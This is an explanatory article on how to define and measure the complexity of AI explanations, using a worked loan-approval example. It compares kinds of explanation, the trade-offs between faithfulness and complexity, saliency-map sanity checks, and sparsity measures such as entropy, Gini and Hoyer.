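# How to define and measure the complexity of AI explanations

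## What it means for one explanation to be simpler than another

An AI system's decision usually has more than one correct explanation, and these differ in length, vocabulary and how hard they are to follow. Researchers in explainable AI use "complexity" to mean how much an explanation contains, or how much effort a person needs to use it. Most of them prefer simpler explanations, other things being equal, but they agree much less on how to measure complexity. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas in this literature and found researchers using the same word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity.

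### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank's model approves loan applicants who meet at least three of five conditions: enough income, low debt, a long credit history, no missed payments and long job tenure. The model rejects an applicant who meets only the job tenure condition. The bank could truthfully tell this applicant any of the following.

- **The contribution list.** Compared with someone who meets all five conditions, income, debt, credit history and missed payments each contributed −1/4 to the output, and job tenure contributed 0. (The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so the contributions add up to the whole difference.)
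- **The guarantee of refusal.** Income, debt and credit history all fall short, and the model refuses everyone who fails those three, whatever else is true of them.
- **The changes.** With a higher income and lower debt, the applicant would have got the loan.
- **The whole rule.** The model approves anyone who meets at least three of the five conditions.

All four explanations match what the model does, so they count as valid. An explanation is valid if its faithfulness (how well it matches the model) reaches a level set before complexity is compared.

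Which explanation is simplest depends on whether we count the conditions that matter in each or also consider how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for. The changes have the fewest conditions, with two. The guarantee has three, the contribution list has four non-zero entries, and the whole rule needs all five. But five conditions that either hold or fail make 32 possible kinds of applicant, and the whole rule gives the decision for all of them in a single sentence. The guarantee covers only four. Covering all 32 takes twenty guarantees, ten for refusal and ten for approval. So an applicant reading one letter may well find the changes simplest, while a clerk who has to answer every applicant will find the whole rule much simpler than twenty guarantees.

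### The kinds of explanation

The contribution list is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The numbers depend on the *reference input* that the method compares against, which here is the applicant who meets everything. Subhash and colleagues point out that such a list does not by itself let anyone work out the output for a different input.

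*Rules* do let people do that. They include decision trees, lists of if-then statements and single sentences like the bank's whole rule. The guarantee of refusal is a rule with a narrower purpose. It is a *sufficient reason*, which is a set of input values that fixes the model's output regardless of the other inputs.

A *counterfactual explanation* states which inputs would have to change for the output to change. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use a related notion, the *contrastive reason*, which is a set of inputs whose modification can alter the prediction. The two notions coincide when we measure the distance between cases by the number of inputs that differ.

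A *surrogate model* is a simpler model built to imitate a complex one, either everywhere or near one case. The loan model hardly needs one, but it shows that the shortest accurate surrogate can give the applicant no information. Suppose we want a surrogate that matches the bank's decision for this applicant and for anyone who differs from them in a single condition. All these people meet at most two conditions, so the bank refuses them all, and the one-word model "refuse" imitates the bank perfectly.

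Finally, a *circuit* is a subset of a neural network's internal parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. If the bank used a neural network, the circuit might be the few units that count the conditions met and compare the total with three.

### The explanation, the model and the search

People use the word "complexity" to describe the explanation, the model behind it, or the work of finding the explanation, and one of these can be complex while another is simple.

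Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, defines model complexity as a measure of the amount of information in a model, and explanation complexity as the model complexity of the explanatory model. If the bank replaced its rule with a neural network of a million weights that gives the same answer in all 32 cases, the model would be far more complex, but all four explanations could stay exactly the same. Herman's definition fits best where the explanation is itself a model, as in Herman's example of a decision tree 40 levels deep that a researcher prunes to 10 levels so that a person can follow it. The definition fits the contribution list less well, because a list of numbers that makes no predictions is hardly a model.

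Computing time is a separate matter. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a decision, such as what the smallest sufficient reason is. The loan model is a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time for perceptrons, which in practice usually means quickly. The same problem is NP-hard for decision trees, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a little surprising, because trees are a textbook example of an easily understood model. Finding the smallest set of changes takes polynomial time for both perceptrons and decision trees but is NP-hard for neural networks.

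Barceló and colleagues propose ranking classes of models by how hard their explanations are to compute, though they do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. The effort of computing an explanation is separate from the effort of reading it. A computer may need a very long time to find a reason that has only three conditions for a person to read. Explaining more of a model's behaviour can also be easier than explaining less. For decision trees, Bassan and colleagues consider reasons that hold with at least a set probability and from which no input can be removed. Finding such a reason is NP-hard for a single decision but takes polynomial time for the model's behaviour as a whole.

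### Parts, bits and effort

We might measure several properties of the explanation itself. The most obvious is the number of parts, such as conditions, rules or non-zero entries. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes size as a common indicator of complexity and lists 51 works under that heading.

Another option is to count bits, the yes-or-no choices needed to state the explanation in an agreed code. This can give a different ranking. Say the bank and the applicant have agreed how many conditions a message will name, so that the message only has to pick out which ones. Five conditions contain ten pairs and also ten triples. Naming the two changes therefore costs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and naming the three conditions in the guarantee costs exactly the same. Now say the applicant already knows which four conditions failed. Six pairs remain but only four triples,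 so the changes cost about 2.6 bits and the guarantee costs 2. The explanation with more parts has become the shorter message. (Theorists who want a measure that does not lean so heavily on one code often turn to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object; *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) uses it in a proof about when short, completely faithful explanations are impossible.)

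The third option is to define complexity as the cognitive effort a user must make to understand the explanation, as Subhash and colleagues do. They prefer effort to size because people are more likely to accept and use explanations that take less effort to understand. But they concede that the formulas researchers compute in practice measure size in some form.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) starts from the limited human capacity to process information, then scores attributions by entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. The score doesn't include the effort a person needs to understand an attribution, and I think the gap between entropy and that effort is wider than it looks. The four equal contributions on the bank's list get the worst entropy score possible for four non-zero entries, yet "the four conditions you failed counted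 equally" is about as easy to grasp as an attribution can be.

Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* tested in four experiments whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes in total or fewer causes left unexplained. People's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes, which is evidence that they do not simply count parts. For example, an illness might separately cut the applicant's income, leave them with medical debts, and keep them in hospital when payments fall due. Mentioning the illness adds a cause to the explanation but reduces the unexplained causes from three to one, so these results suggest that people would tend to prefer the longer explanation.

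*Sparsity* is a narrower idea that is often used in place of simplicity. An explanation is sparse if it uses few of the available parts, or puts most of its weight on a few of them. Sparsity therefore depends on how many parts were available. An explanation that changes two inputs is very sparse if there were five hundred to choose from and not especially sparse if there were five, but the applicant reads two conditions either way. An explanation can also be simple without being sparse. The bank's whole rule fits in one short sentence, even though it uses every input and weights them all equally.

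### Two reasons to want simplicity

One reason to prefer simple explanations is that they may be more likely to be true. This is a common reading of Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more than we need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes two kinds of simplicity. Elegance concerns the number and complexity of a theory's principles, and parsimony concerns the number of kinds of thing it posits. Making a theory simpler in one way often makes it more complex in the other. For example, postulating Neptune added a planet to the solar system but let astronomers avoid complicating the laws of motion. The encyclopedia also distinguishes the claim that it is rational to believe the simpler theory from the claim that it is rational to work with it.

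The claim about belief is much harder to defend. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, says that the practical appeal of simple theories is obvious and that the puzzle is how simplicity could be a guide to truth. Statistics offers a partial answer. A curve with many adjustable parameters can pass through every data point, but it then fits the measurement errors too, so a curve with fewer parameters may predict new points better. There is no agreed penalty for complexity, however. Two standard criteria for choosing a curve, AIC and BIC, both subtract a penalty for each parameter, but with a thousand data points the BIC penalty is about three and a half times as large. What works for curves also may not work elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who thought Occam's razor useful in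 physics but dangerous in biology.

Very little of this applies to the loan, because the bank's four explanations are all true together. The changes are shorter than the whole rule, but that doesn't make them truer. Occam's razor becomes relevant when the explanation is a guess. Suppose an outside auditor can only submit test applications, and after a dozen of them, two hypotheses fit the results: "at least three of five", and the same rule with an exception for some combination the auditor never tried. The auditor then has some reason to believe the shorter one. Researchers who infer a circuit from a limited set of experiments are in a similar position.

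People do not distinguish between these cases. The experiments in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007) suggest that people initially assign a higher probability to explanations with fewer causes, and need disproportionate evidence before they favour a more complex one. An applicant might therefore find a short letter more believable just because the bank left things out.

The other reason for simplicity is practical. People have limited attention and working memory, and they want an explanation for some purpose. They allow for this when they explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes how people offer only a small subset of the causes they know of. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), they usually pick one or two causes, and the person receiving the explanation can typically fill in the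 rest.

### Simple compared with what, in which words, for whom

If the reason for simplicity is that somebody has to use the explanation, then complexity cannot be a property of the explanation alone.

How simple an explanation is depends partly on the alternative it addresses. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that accounts of explanation across several disciplines agree that explanations are contrastive, meaning they answer "why this rather than that?" Suppose the applicant, who meets only the job tenure condition, asks why a neighbour got a loan. If the neighbour meets the income, debt and job tenure conditions, the answer has two parts, income and debt. If the neighbour meets all five conditions, a full list of the differences has four parts, even though meeting any two of those four conditions would have been enough for the applicant to get the loan.

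Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary available. "At least three of five" is one phrase, but a bank that can only write if-then rules joining conditions with "and" needs ten rules of three conditions each to say the same thing, which raises the count of conditions from five to thirty. Philosophers call this language relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that certain measures from information theory become independent of the choice of language in the limit, but this helps little with a rule about five conditions. Adding a term to the vocabulary can also change an explanation's length. If the bank calls failing both the credit history and missed payments conditions a "weak record", it has created a *cognitive chunk*, a named concept that stands for several conditions. Letters become shorter for staff who know the term, but longer for applicants because they need it defined.

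The right level of complexity also depends on who receives the explanation. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a fairly short list on which every item would make a difference. The scientist can rule out false leads and will accept a long list, but doesn't want to miss anything. Herman likewise suggests that the best level of complexity may depend on the user's expectations and expertise, but worries that an explanation tailored to please its reader can become less faithful to the model.

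In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested explanations generated for an artificial agent's decisions. They concluded that the important question is which causal information is relevant to a person in a specific context, not whether people prefer simple or complex explanations. For example, one letter to the loan applicant might recommend a higher income and lower debt, and another a longer credit history and no missed payments. Both letters name two conditions, but if the applicant needs the money by next month, only the first offers anything to try.

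## Making candidate explanations comparable

A complexity score depends on the question an explanation answers, what we count as one part, and how closely the explanation has to match the model. If two candidates differ on any of these, we learn very little from comparing their scores, so we should settle all three before computing any scores.

### Fix the question

The applicant wants to know why the model refused them, as opposed to approving them. That is the only possible contrast when a model has two outputs, but many models have more. Suppose the bank adds a third output, so that the model refuses people who meet at most one condition, refers people who meet two to a loan officer, and approves everyone else. Our applicant still meets only job tenure. They would need two changes to be approved but only one to be referred, so "why refused, as opposed to referred?" has the shorter answer.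 If we count guarantees instead, the order reverses, because three of the applicant's failed conditions are enough to rule out approval, while all four are needed to rule out a referral.

Changing the reference input also changes the question an explanation answers. If the bank compared the applicant with the neighbour who meets the income, debt and job tenure requirements, its list would shrink from four contributions of −1/4 to two of −1/2, but the shorter list would not be a simpler answer to the original question.

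Some popular methods leave the contrast out. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small model to the behaviour of a large one near a single case. LIME treats each class separately, so it answers "why refused?" without specifying an alternative outcome. We could instead fit the small model to the difference between the scores of the two classes we want to contrast.

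### Fix what counts as one part

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the inputs a model uses from the parts of an explanation a person reads. An image classifier takes in pixels, for example, but LIME describes the image in super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. If we divide a 224 by 224 pixel image into 80 super-pixels, an explanation that highlights four of them covers about 2,500 pixels, so we could report its size as 4 super-pixels or as 2,500 pixels.

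The same thing happens with tables of data. Suppose the bank starts using the applicant's region, stored as twenty yes/no columns, one per region. An applicant differs from a reference applicant in another region in two columns. If the reference is instead an average over all applicants, and every region has some, then all twenty columns differ. So where someone lives can count as 1, 2 or 20. Adding up the columns' contributions gives one number, but contributions of +0.3 and −0.3 would cancel and make the region look irrelevant. Treating the region as one input from the start is safer, and it also avoids running the model on applicants who live in two regions at once.

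Splitting an input into correlated ones can change the weights as well as the count. Suppose the bank replaces its income figure with this year's income and last year's, and treats the income condition as met only if both are high enough. The two nearly always agree, and our applicant falls short on both. The contributions on the bank's list are Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from the reference case's values to the applicant's. After the split, the list has five contributions instead of four: −4/15 each for debt, credit history and missed payments, and −1/10 for each income figure. Income's share of the total falls from 25% to 20%, although the bank's policy has barely changed.

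*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a similar effect in an experiment with SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. The researchers kept one category of the feature "race", merged the others, and trained a new classifier. Whichever category they kept, the average SHAP value of race fell, and race was the most important feature for far fewer people. Some of this shift may reflect a real change in the model, because they retrained it. But an auditor who saw only the explanations would conclude that race mattered less, and could not tell why.

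Coarser units can hide complexity. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses short logical rules to approximate networks that predict which recipes people prefer. To keep the computation manageable, it first applies principal component analysis, which replaces many features with a few weighted mixtures of them. A rule about one mixture has only one condition, but to understand it, a reader has to check which features the mixture combines. Coarse units can also rule out a faithful explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no selection of super-pixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

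The choice of units can determine which method looks simplest. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models, and LIME produced the most concentrated maps on seven of them. The paper warns against reading this as a ranking of quality, because LIME works with super-pixels while other methods score every pixel. Grad-CAM, also in the comparison, usually starts from a 7-by-7 grid and stretches it over the image, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels.

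Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose scoring the units separately from the explanation built out of them. They compare the units to an alphabet and the explanation method to a grammar. They score the units by mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Simple units reveal little about the details of the original input, but they should still reveal a lot about the output. DFKI, a German AI research centre, includes the mutual information between units and input in its catalogue of complexity measures. For most purposes, it is enough to count whatever the explainee would regard as one thing, use the same units for every candidate, and report the raw count alongside.

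### Set a minimum faithfulness

Before we can set the level of faithfulness that makes an explanation valid, we need a way to measure it. For a surrogate model, the natural measure is how often it agrees with the original, but this depends heavily on which inputs we compare them on. The one-word surrogate "refuse" matched the bank's original two-output model perfectly among people who differ from our applicant in at most one condition. If we include people who differ in two conditions, it agrees in only 10 of 16 cases. Over all 32 kinds of applicant, it agrees in half. Fossemò and colleagues define an explanation as a low-complexity model that approximates the original with high fidelity on a suitable region of inputs, so whether a surrogate counts as an explanation depends heavily on which region we consider suitable.

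The measure can also mislead. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a decision tree to identify which of twelve copyists wrote a passage of a medieval Bible, then used LIME to explain one of its decisions. LIME reports a score, R², for how well its small model fits the tree near the passage being explained. With the original features the score was 0.13, so a minimum of 0.3 would have ruled out the explanation. When they overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value, the score rose to 0.39, enough to pass, but the explanation was worse. One of the overwritten features was the distance between columns, which the tree used for this decision, and LIME now gave incorrect evidence for and against the copyist.

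Attributions make no predictions, so researchers often test them by changing the inputs with large scores and watching the output. This does not always work either. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a standard test called faithfulness correlation gave every method an average score between −0.07 and 0.09. Scores varied far more than that between individual images, and a statistical test could not distinguish the methods. The faithfulness test used 20 runs per image instead of the default 100, so another configuration might work better. But with scores like these, requiring a minimum faithfulness score would select methods more or less at random.

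Even a good measure will often rate several candidate explanations about equally. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared three attribution methods on networks that plan vehicle routes. Changing the location that a method ranked highest altered the network's decision at rates that differed by at most 0.02 across the three methods. Yet the methods did not all identify the same family of features as important. The paper therefore scores faithfulness and concentration separately.

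### Four ways to combine faithfulness and complexity

The five-condition model is too small to show the trade-off well, so we will use a hypothetical larger lender whose model has thirty inputs. Four surrogates approximate the model's behaviour near one applicant. They use 2, 4, 5 and 9 features, and they agree with the model on 80%, 93%, 92% and 95% of nearby cases, respectively.

If we require at least 90% agreement, the two-feature surrogate is invalid. The four-feature surrogate dominates the five-feature one because it is smaller and agrees more often. That leaves four features or nine, and we choose four. The table shows how this choice changes under three methods, none of which ever selects the five-feature surrogate.

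| Method | Chooses 2 features | Chooses 4 features | Chooses 9 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness floor | 80% or lower | above 80%, up to 93% | above 93%, up to 95% |
| Complexity cap | 2 or 3 features | 4 to 8 features | 9 or more features |
| Weighted sum (λ) | above 6.5 | between 0.4 and 6.5 | below 0.4 |

**The weighted sum** adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of unfaithfulness and picks the candidate with the lowest total. Here the total is the percentage of cases where the surrogate disagrees with the model, plus λ times the number of features. With λ = 1 the four totals are 22, 11, 13 and 14, so four features wins. LIME's objective has this form:

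explanation = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, g is a candidate surrogate, and Ω(g) is its complexity, such as the number of non-zero weights. L measures how unfaithful g is to f near the case x. To compute it, LIME makes altered copies of the case by removing some of its parts, runs f and g on each copy, and adds up the squared differences between their outputs. The weighting πₓ makes copies closer to x count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues write the formula without a λ, while Subhash and colleagues put one in front of Ω in their survey.

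Using the sum requires choosing λ, the number of percentage points of agreement we would give up to remove one feature, and few people have a considered opinion about that. The meaning of λ also depends on how we count features. A λ that suits region counted as one input will be far too large if region is counted as twenty columns. Finally, the sum can never select some reasonable candidates. Suppose we add a surrogate with three features and 85% agreement. No other candidate dominates it, and a floor of 85% would select it, but no λ gives it the lowest total, because it beats the two-feature surrogate only when λ is below 5 and the four-feature one only when λ is above 8.

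**The complexity cap** selects the most faithful candidate that is small enough. LIME does this in practice, despite its formula. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity for any surrogate with more than K features and to zero otherwise, then approximate the answer by selecting K features before fitting their weights. A cap is easy to explain to a designer who has room for three lines on a screen, but it always produces an explanation, even if the best one available is unfaithful. With a cap of three, our applicant would get the surrogate that is wrong in one nearby case out of five, with no warning on the screen. Estimating the faithfulness and showing it to the user, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, would help.

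**The faithfulness floor** selects the simplest candidate that meets a minimum level of faithfulness. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez build one into their measure of effective complexity, which counts the top-ranked features needed to keep the expected error below a tolerance. A floor doesn't show how close the decision was. If we tested our four-feature surrogate on 200 cases, its 93% agreement would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so its true agreement could plausibly be below 90%. A floor also doesn't show which cases the surrogate gets wrong. If the model refuses 92% of nearby applicants, always answering "refuse" clears the 90% floor with no features but gets every approval wrong. It makes sense to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, and to set the floor above the score of a constant answer.

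**The full trade-off curve** keeps every candidate that no other dominates, here the surrogates with two, four and nine features. Subhash and colleagues cite a proposal by Gilpin and colleagues to judge explanations along the whole curve, from maximum faithfulness to minimum complexity. This hides the least information. For example, it shows that going from two features to four adds 13 points of agreement, while going from four to nine adds only two. But somebody still has to choose a point, and the curve covers only the candidates that were generated. Faithfulness and simplicity provably conflict in some settings, but a bad curve may just be the result of a poor search.

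The floor seems the best default for choosing a single letter to send, because someone then has to state how much error is acceptable, but the curve is better for comparing methods.

### Clean pictures that barely depend on the model

Suppose the bank sends every refused applicant the same letter citing income and debt. The letter is short and usually plausible, but it would stay the same if the bank replaced its model. In 2018, researchers showed that some of the most attractive explanations of image classifiers were similarly insensitive to changes in the model.

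These explanations are heat maps of the pixels that matter. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and it tends to look like noise. Guided backpropagation produces much crisper maps by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) reports that the gradient map changed greatly depending on which class was being explained, while the guided map hardly changed. It also proves that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whatever the class. The guided maps look clean because they are partly copies of the photograph, and they are useless for explaining why the network chose "cat" rather than "dog".

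Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this concern in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checked whether the maps changed. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Second, they trained networks on shuffled labels, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. They also noted that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

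The evidence on smoothing is less damning. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that averaging more copies made one classifier's maps up to 1.4 times more similar to the gradient maps of a different classifier. Guided backpropagation raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. Some convergence is unsurprising because the second classifier's gradients are naturally smooth, but the two models would still be harder to tell apart from the smoothed maps.

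Recent tests still find the problem, including in newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from the SplitLRP method barely changed after the researchers randomized the last three feed-forward layers of a network. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomizing the final classifier left SmoothGrad maps with a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. This test used only 40 images, and the SmoothGrad correlation fell to about 0.3 when the researchers randomized deeper layers.

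How badly a method appears to perform depends on how we measure similarity. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomized nearly all the weights of three networks. On two of them, the LIME maps from before and after randomization had a similarity of about 0.86 when compared by edges and shapes, but only about 0.25 when compared by pixel ranking. The outlines survive because LIME takes its super-pixels from the image, not from the model. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found an even larger gap for one smooth map. Its cosine similarity after randomization was 0.963, but the overlap between the most important tenth of patches was close to chance.

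Researchers also disagree about what the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task, and found that guided backpropagation passed a modified test in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both of the original tests and still be uninformative. For example, a method that drew random dots would pass easily. Failing is therefore a good reason to investigate a candidate before scoring its complexity, but a candidate that passes may still fall below the floor.

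*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) provides more direct evidence from deleting and restoring pixels in 200 test images. It compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, whose maps were sharper and sparser but less faithful on every measure. Masking each image with its Grad-CAM++ map reduced the model's confidence by 97% on average, because the map left out context that the network was using. Masked images are unlike anything in normal use, which may exaggerate the drop, but ranking the maps by sparsity alone would have put the less faithful ones first.

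## Measuring how concentrated a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, and the usual measures of its complexity reflect how much of the total weight falls on a few of them. These measures need only the list, so they take little compute, whereas some other measures require running the model again. They ignore the signs of the numbers, so evidence for and against an output counts alike. They also ignore which feature has which number, so a list with all its weight on the applicant's income gets the same score as one with all its weight on the applicant's star sign.

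### Four formulas

Let aᵢ be the attribution of feature i, N the number of features, and pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ| the feature's share of the total. The bank's list has four contributions of −1/4 and one of 0, so the shares are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

The simplest measure is a count of the features above some threshold. With a threshold of zero this is the *L0* count, the number of non-zero entries, which is 4 for the bank's list. Zero is rarely a good threshold, though. As Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out, L0 treats a minute value the same as a large one, which makes it useless when there is noise. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, use a threshold of 0.1 and report a share instead of a count:

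share = (number of features with |aᵢ| ≥ 0.1) / N

The bank's list gets 4/5. But if the bank had twelve conditions that all contributed equally, each would contribute about 0.083, which is below the threshold, and the score would be 0 even though there would be twelve conditions to read. Dhaini and colleagues therefore treat a score of 0 as undesirable. Setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest attribution would avoid the problem.

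Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define complexity as the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, H, is 0 when one feature has all the weight and ln N when every feature has the same weight. The units are not very intuitive, but e^H is the number of equally weighted features that would have the same entropy. For the bank's list, H is ln 4, or about 1.39, so e^H is 4.

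The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute values of attributions. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, the formula is:

G = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (N − k + ½) / N

This is easier to interpret if we rank the features from largest to smallest instead. Let r̄ be the average rank, weighted by each feature's share. Then the Gini index is G = 1 − (2r̄ − 1)/N. The bank's list has N = 5 features, with the weight split equally among the first four, so r̄ = 2.5 and G = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. G is 0 when all features have equal weight and nearly 1 when only one feature among very many matters.

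The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the absolute values with the square root of the sum of squares:

Hoyer = (√N − Σ|aᵢ| / √Σaᵢ²) / (√N − 1)

The ratio in the middle is 1 if only one feature has weight and √N if all have the same weight. The measure therefore runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single feature. The bank's list scores 0.19. SAS's *Hoyer's sparseness measure* (2026) explains that the measure depends on relative magnitudes, not the number of zeros, so a list with no zeros can still score highly.

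### Where the measures disagree

Suppose another lender's model also has five conditions, and two equally faithful attribution methods explain the same refusal differently. Explanation A puts 0.82 of the weight on income and 0.045 on each of the other four conditions. Explanation B puts 0.5 on income, 0.5 on debt and nothing on the rest.

| | Bank's list | A | B | B plus 95 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
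| Features above 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Features at 0.1 or above | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gini (higher is sparser) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Hoyer (higher is sparser) | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

B is simpler by entropy, while A is sparser by Gini and Hoyer. By count, B is simpler with a threshold of zero, but A is simpler with a threshold of 0.1. The gaps in entropy and Gini are small enough to ignore in practice, but the gap in Hoyer is not, because squaring the values gives more weight to the one large contribution.

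We can tell in advance when such disagreements are possible by adding up each explanation's shares, starting with the largest. A's total is 0.82 after one feature and 0.865 after two, while B's is 0.5 after one and 1 after two. Because A's total is higher at first but lower after two features, the answer depends on how much weight a measure gives the top feature compared with the tail. If one explanation's total is higher at some point and never lower, then entropy, Gini and Hoyer must all rate that explanation as more concentrated. For example, B's total is never lower than that of the bank's own list, and all three measures rate B as simpler.

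These disagreements also occur in real data. Dhaini and colleagues tested whether attributions for language models were more complex for sentences about one gender than the other. One of their datasets, GECO, consists of pairs of sentences that are identical except for words like "she" and "he". On GECO, the Gini index showed a statistically significant difference in 70% of runs and the threshold share in 49.5%. The two measures disagreed much more in some individual cases. On a second dataset, about stereotypes, the Gini index showed a significant difference in all five runs for gradient attributions of a small model called TinyBERT, while the threshold share showed none. For SHAP attributions of the larger BERT model, the threshold share showed a significant difference in all five runs and the Gini index in only two. An auditor who used only one of these measures could have reached the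 opposite conclusion from an auditor who used the other about whether the explanations treated men and women alike.

Shortening the lists can also reverse a ranking. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares attributions to single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. These produce lists of very different lengths, so the paper cuts all the lists for a given text to the same length before computing entropy. This is fairer than comparing lists of different lengths, but the formula then rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, so the removed weights no longer affect the score. If we cut A and B to their top two features, the entropy of A falls from 0.72 to 0.20 while B stays at 0.69, so A goes from slightly more complex than B to much simpler. It would be sensible to report how much weight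 the cut removed, which here is 13.5% for A and nothing for B.

The last column of the table shows a bigger problem, which is that sparsity depends on how many parts were available. Suppose the lender starts collecting 95 more pieces of information, none of which affects the decision. The letter and its entropy stay the same, but the Gini index rises from 0.60 to 0.98. When m of the N features share the weight equally and the rest have none, the Gini index is 1 − m/N. Two features out of a hundred therefore get the same score as twenty out of a thousand.

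Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln N, brings back the same problem. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, normalizes entropy to compare documents with different numbers of features. For B, adding the zeros would lower this normalized entropy from 0.43 to 0.15. With Gini, using N(1 − G) instead of G removes the effect of added zeros. Like e^H, N(1 − G) equals m when m features share the weight equally. It is 4 for the bank's list, 1.9 for A and 2 for B.

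The effect matters most for images, where N is very large. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers with five sets of interacting pixels. Raising the maximum size of a set from 250 to 5,000 pixels lowered the Gini index from 0.99 to 0.85. If the image has the usual 224 by 224 pixels, five sets of 250 cover at most 2.5% of it, which guarantees a Gini index of at least 0.975 however the method distributes the weight. So a score of 0.99 mostly reflects the size limit. Faithfulness, measured by how far accuracy fell when the top-ranked pixels were replaced, dropped only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.37. In another comparison, on photographs of birds, removing the image segmentation model that guided the choice of pixels raised the Gini index for all four networks but lowered faithfulness for three of them.

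### Six criteria from the study of wealth

Hurley and Rickard tried to settle which measure of sparsity is best by listing how a good one should behave. Four of their six criteria come from work on the distribution of wealth, and they explain all six in terms of money:

- **Robin Hood.** Taking from a richer person and giving to a poorer one, without reversing their positions, reduces sparsity.
- **Scaling.** Multiplying everyone's wealth by the same positive number changes nothing.
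- **Rising tide.** Giving everyone the same extra amount reduces sparsity, unless they were all equal already.
- **Cloning.** Combining a population with an identical copy of itself changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates.** Once one person is rich enough, making that person richer increases sparsity.
- **Babies.** Adding people who own nothing increases sparsity.

Some of the criteria follow from others. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood, scaling and cloning also satisfies babies.

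Of the fifteen measures they tested, only the Gini index met all six criteria. The Hoyer measure failed only cloning. Their version of L0 met just scaling and babies, and it met babies only because they count the zeros. Researchers who study explanations usually count the non-zero entries, and that number stays the same when we add a zero. (According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the journal version of Hurley and Rickard's paper names a second measure that meets all six, the pq-mean.)

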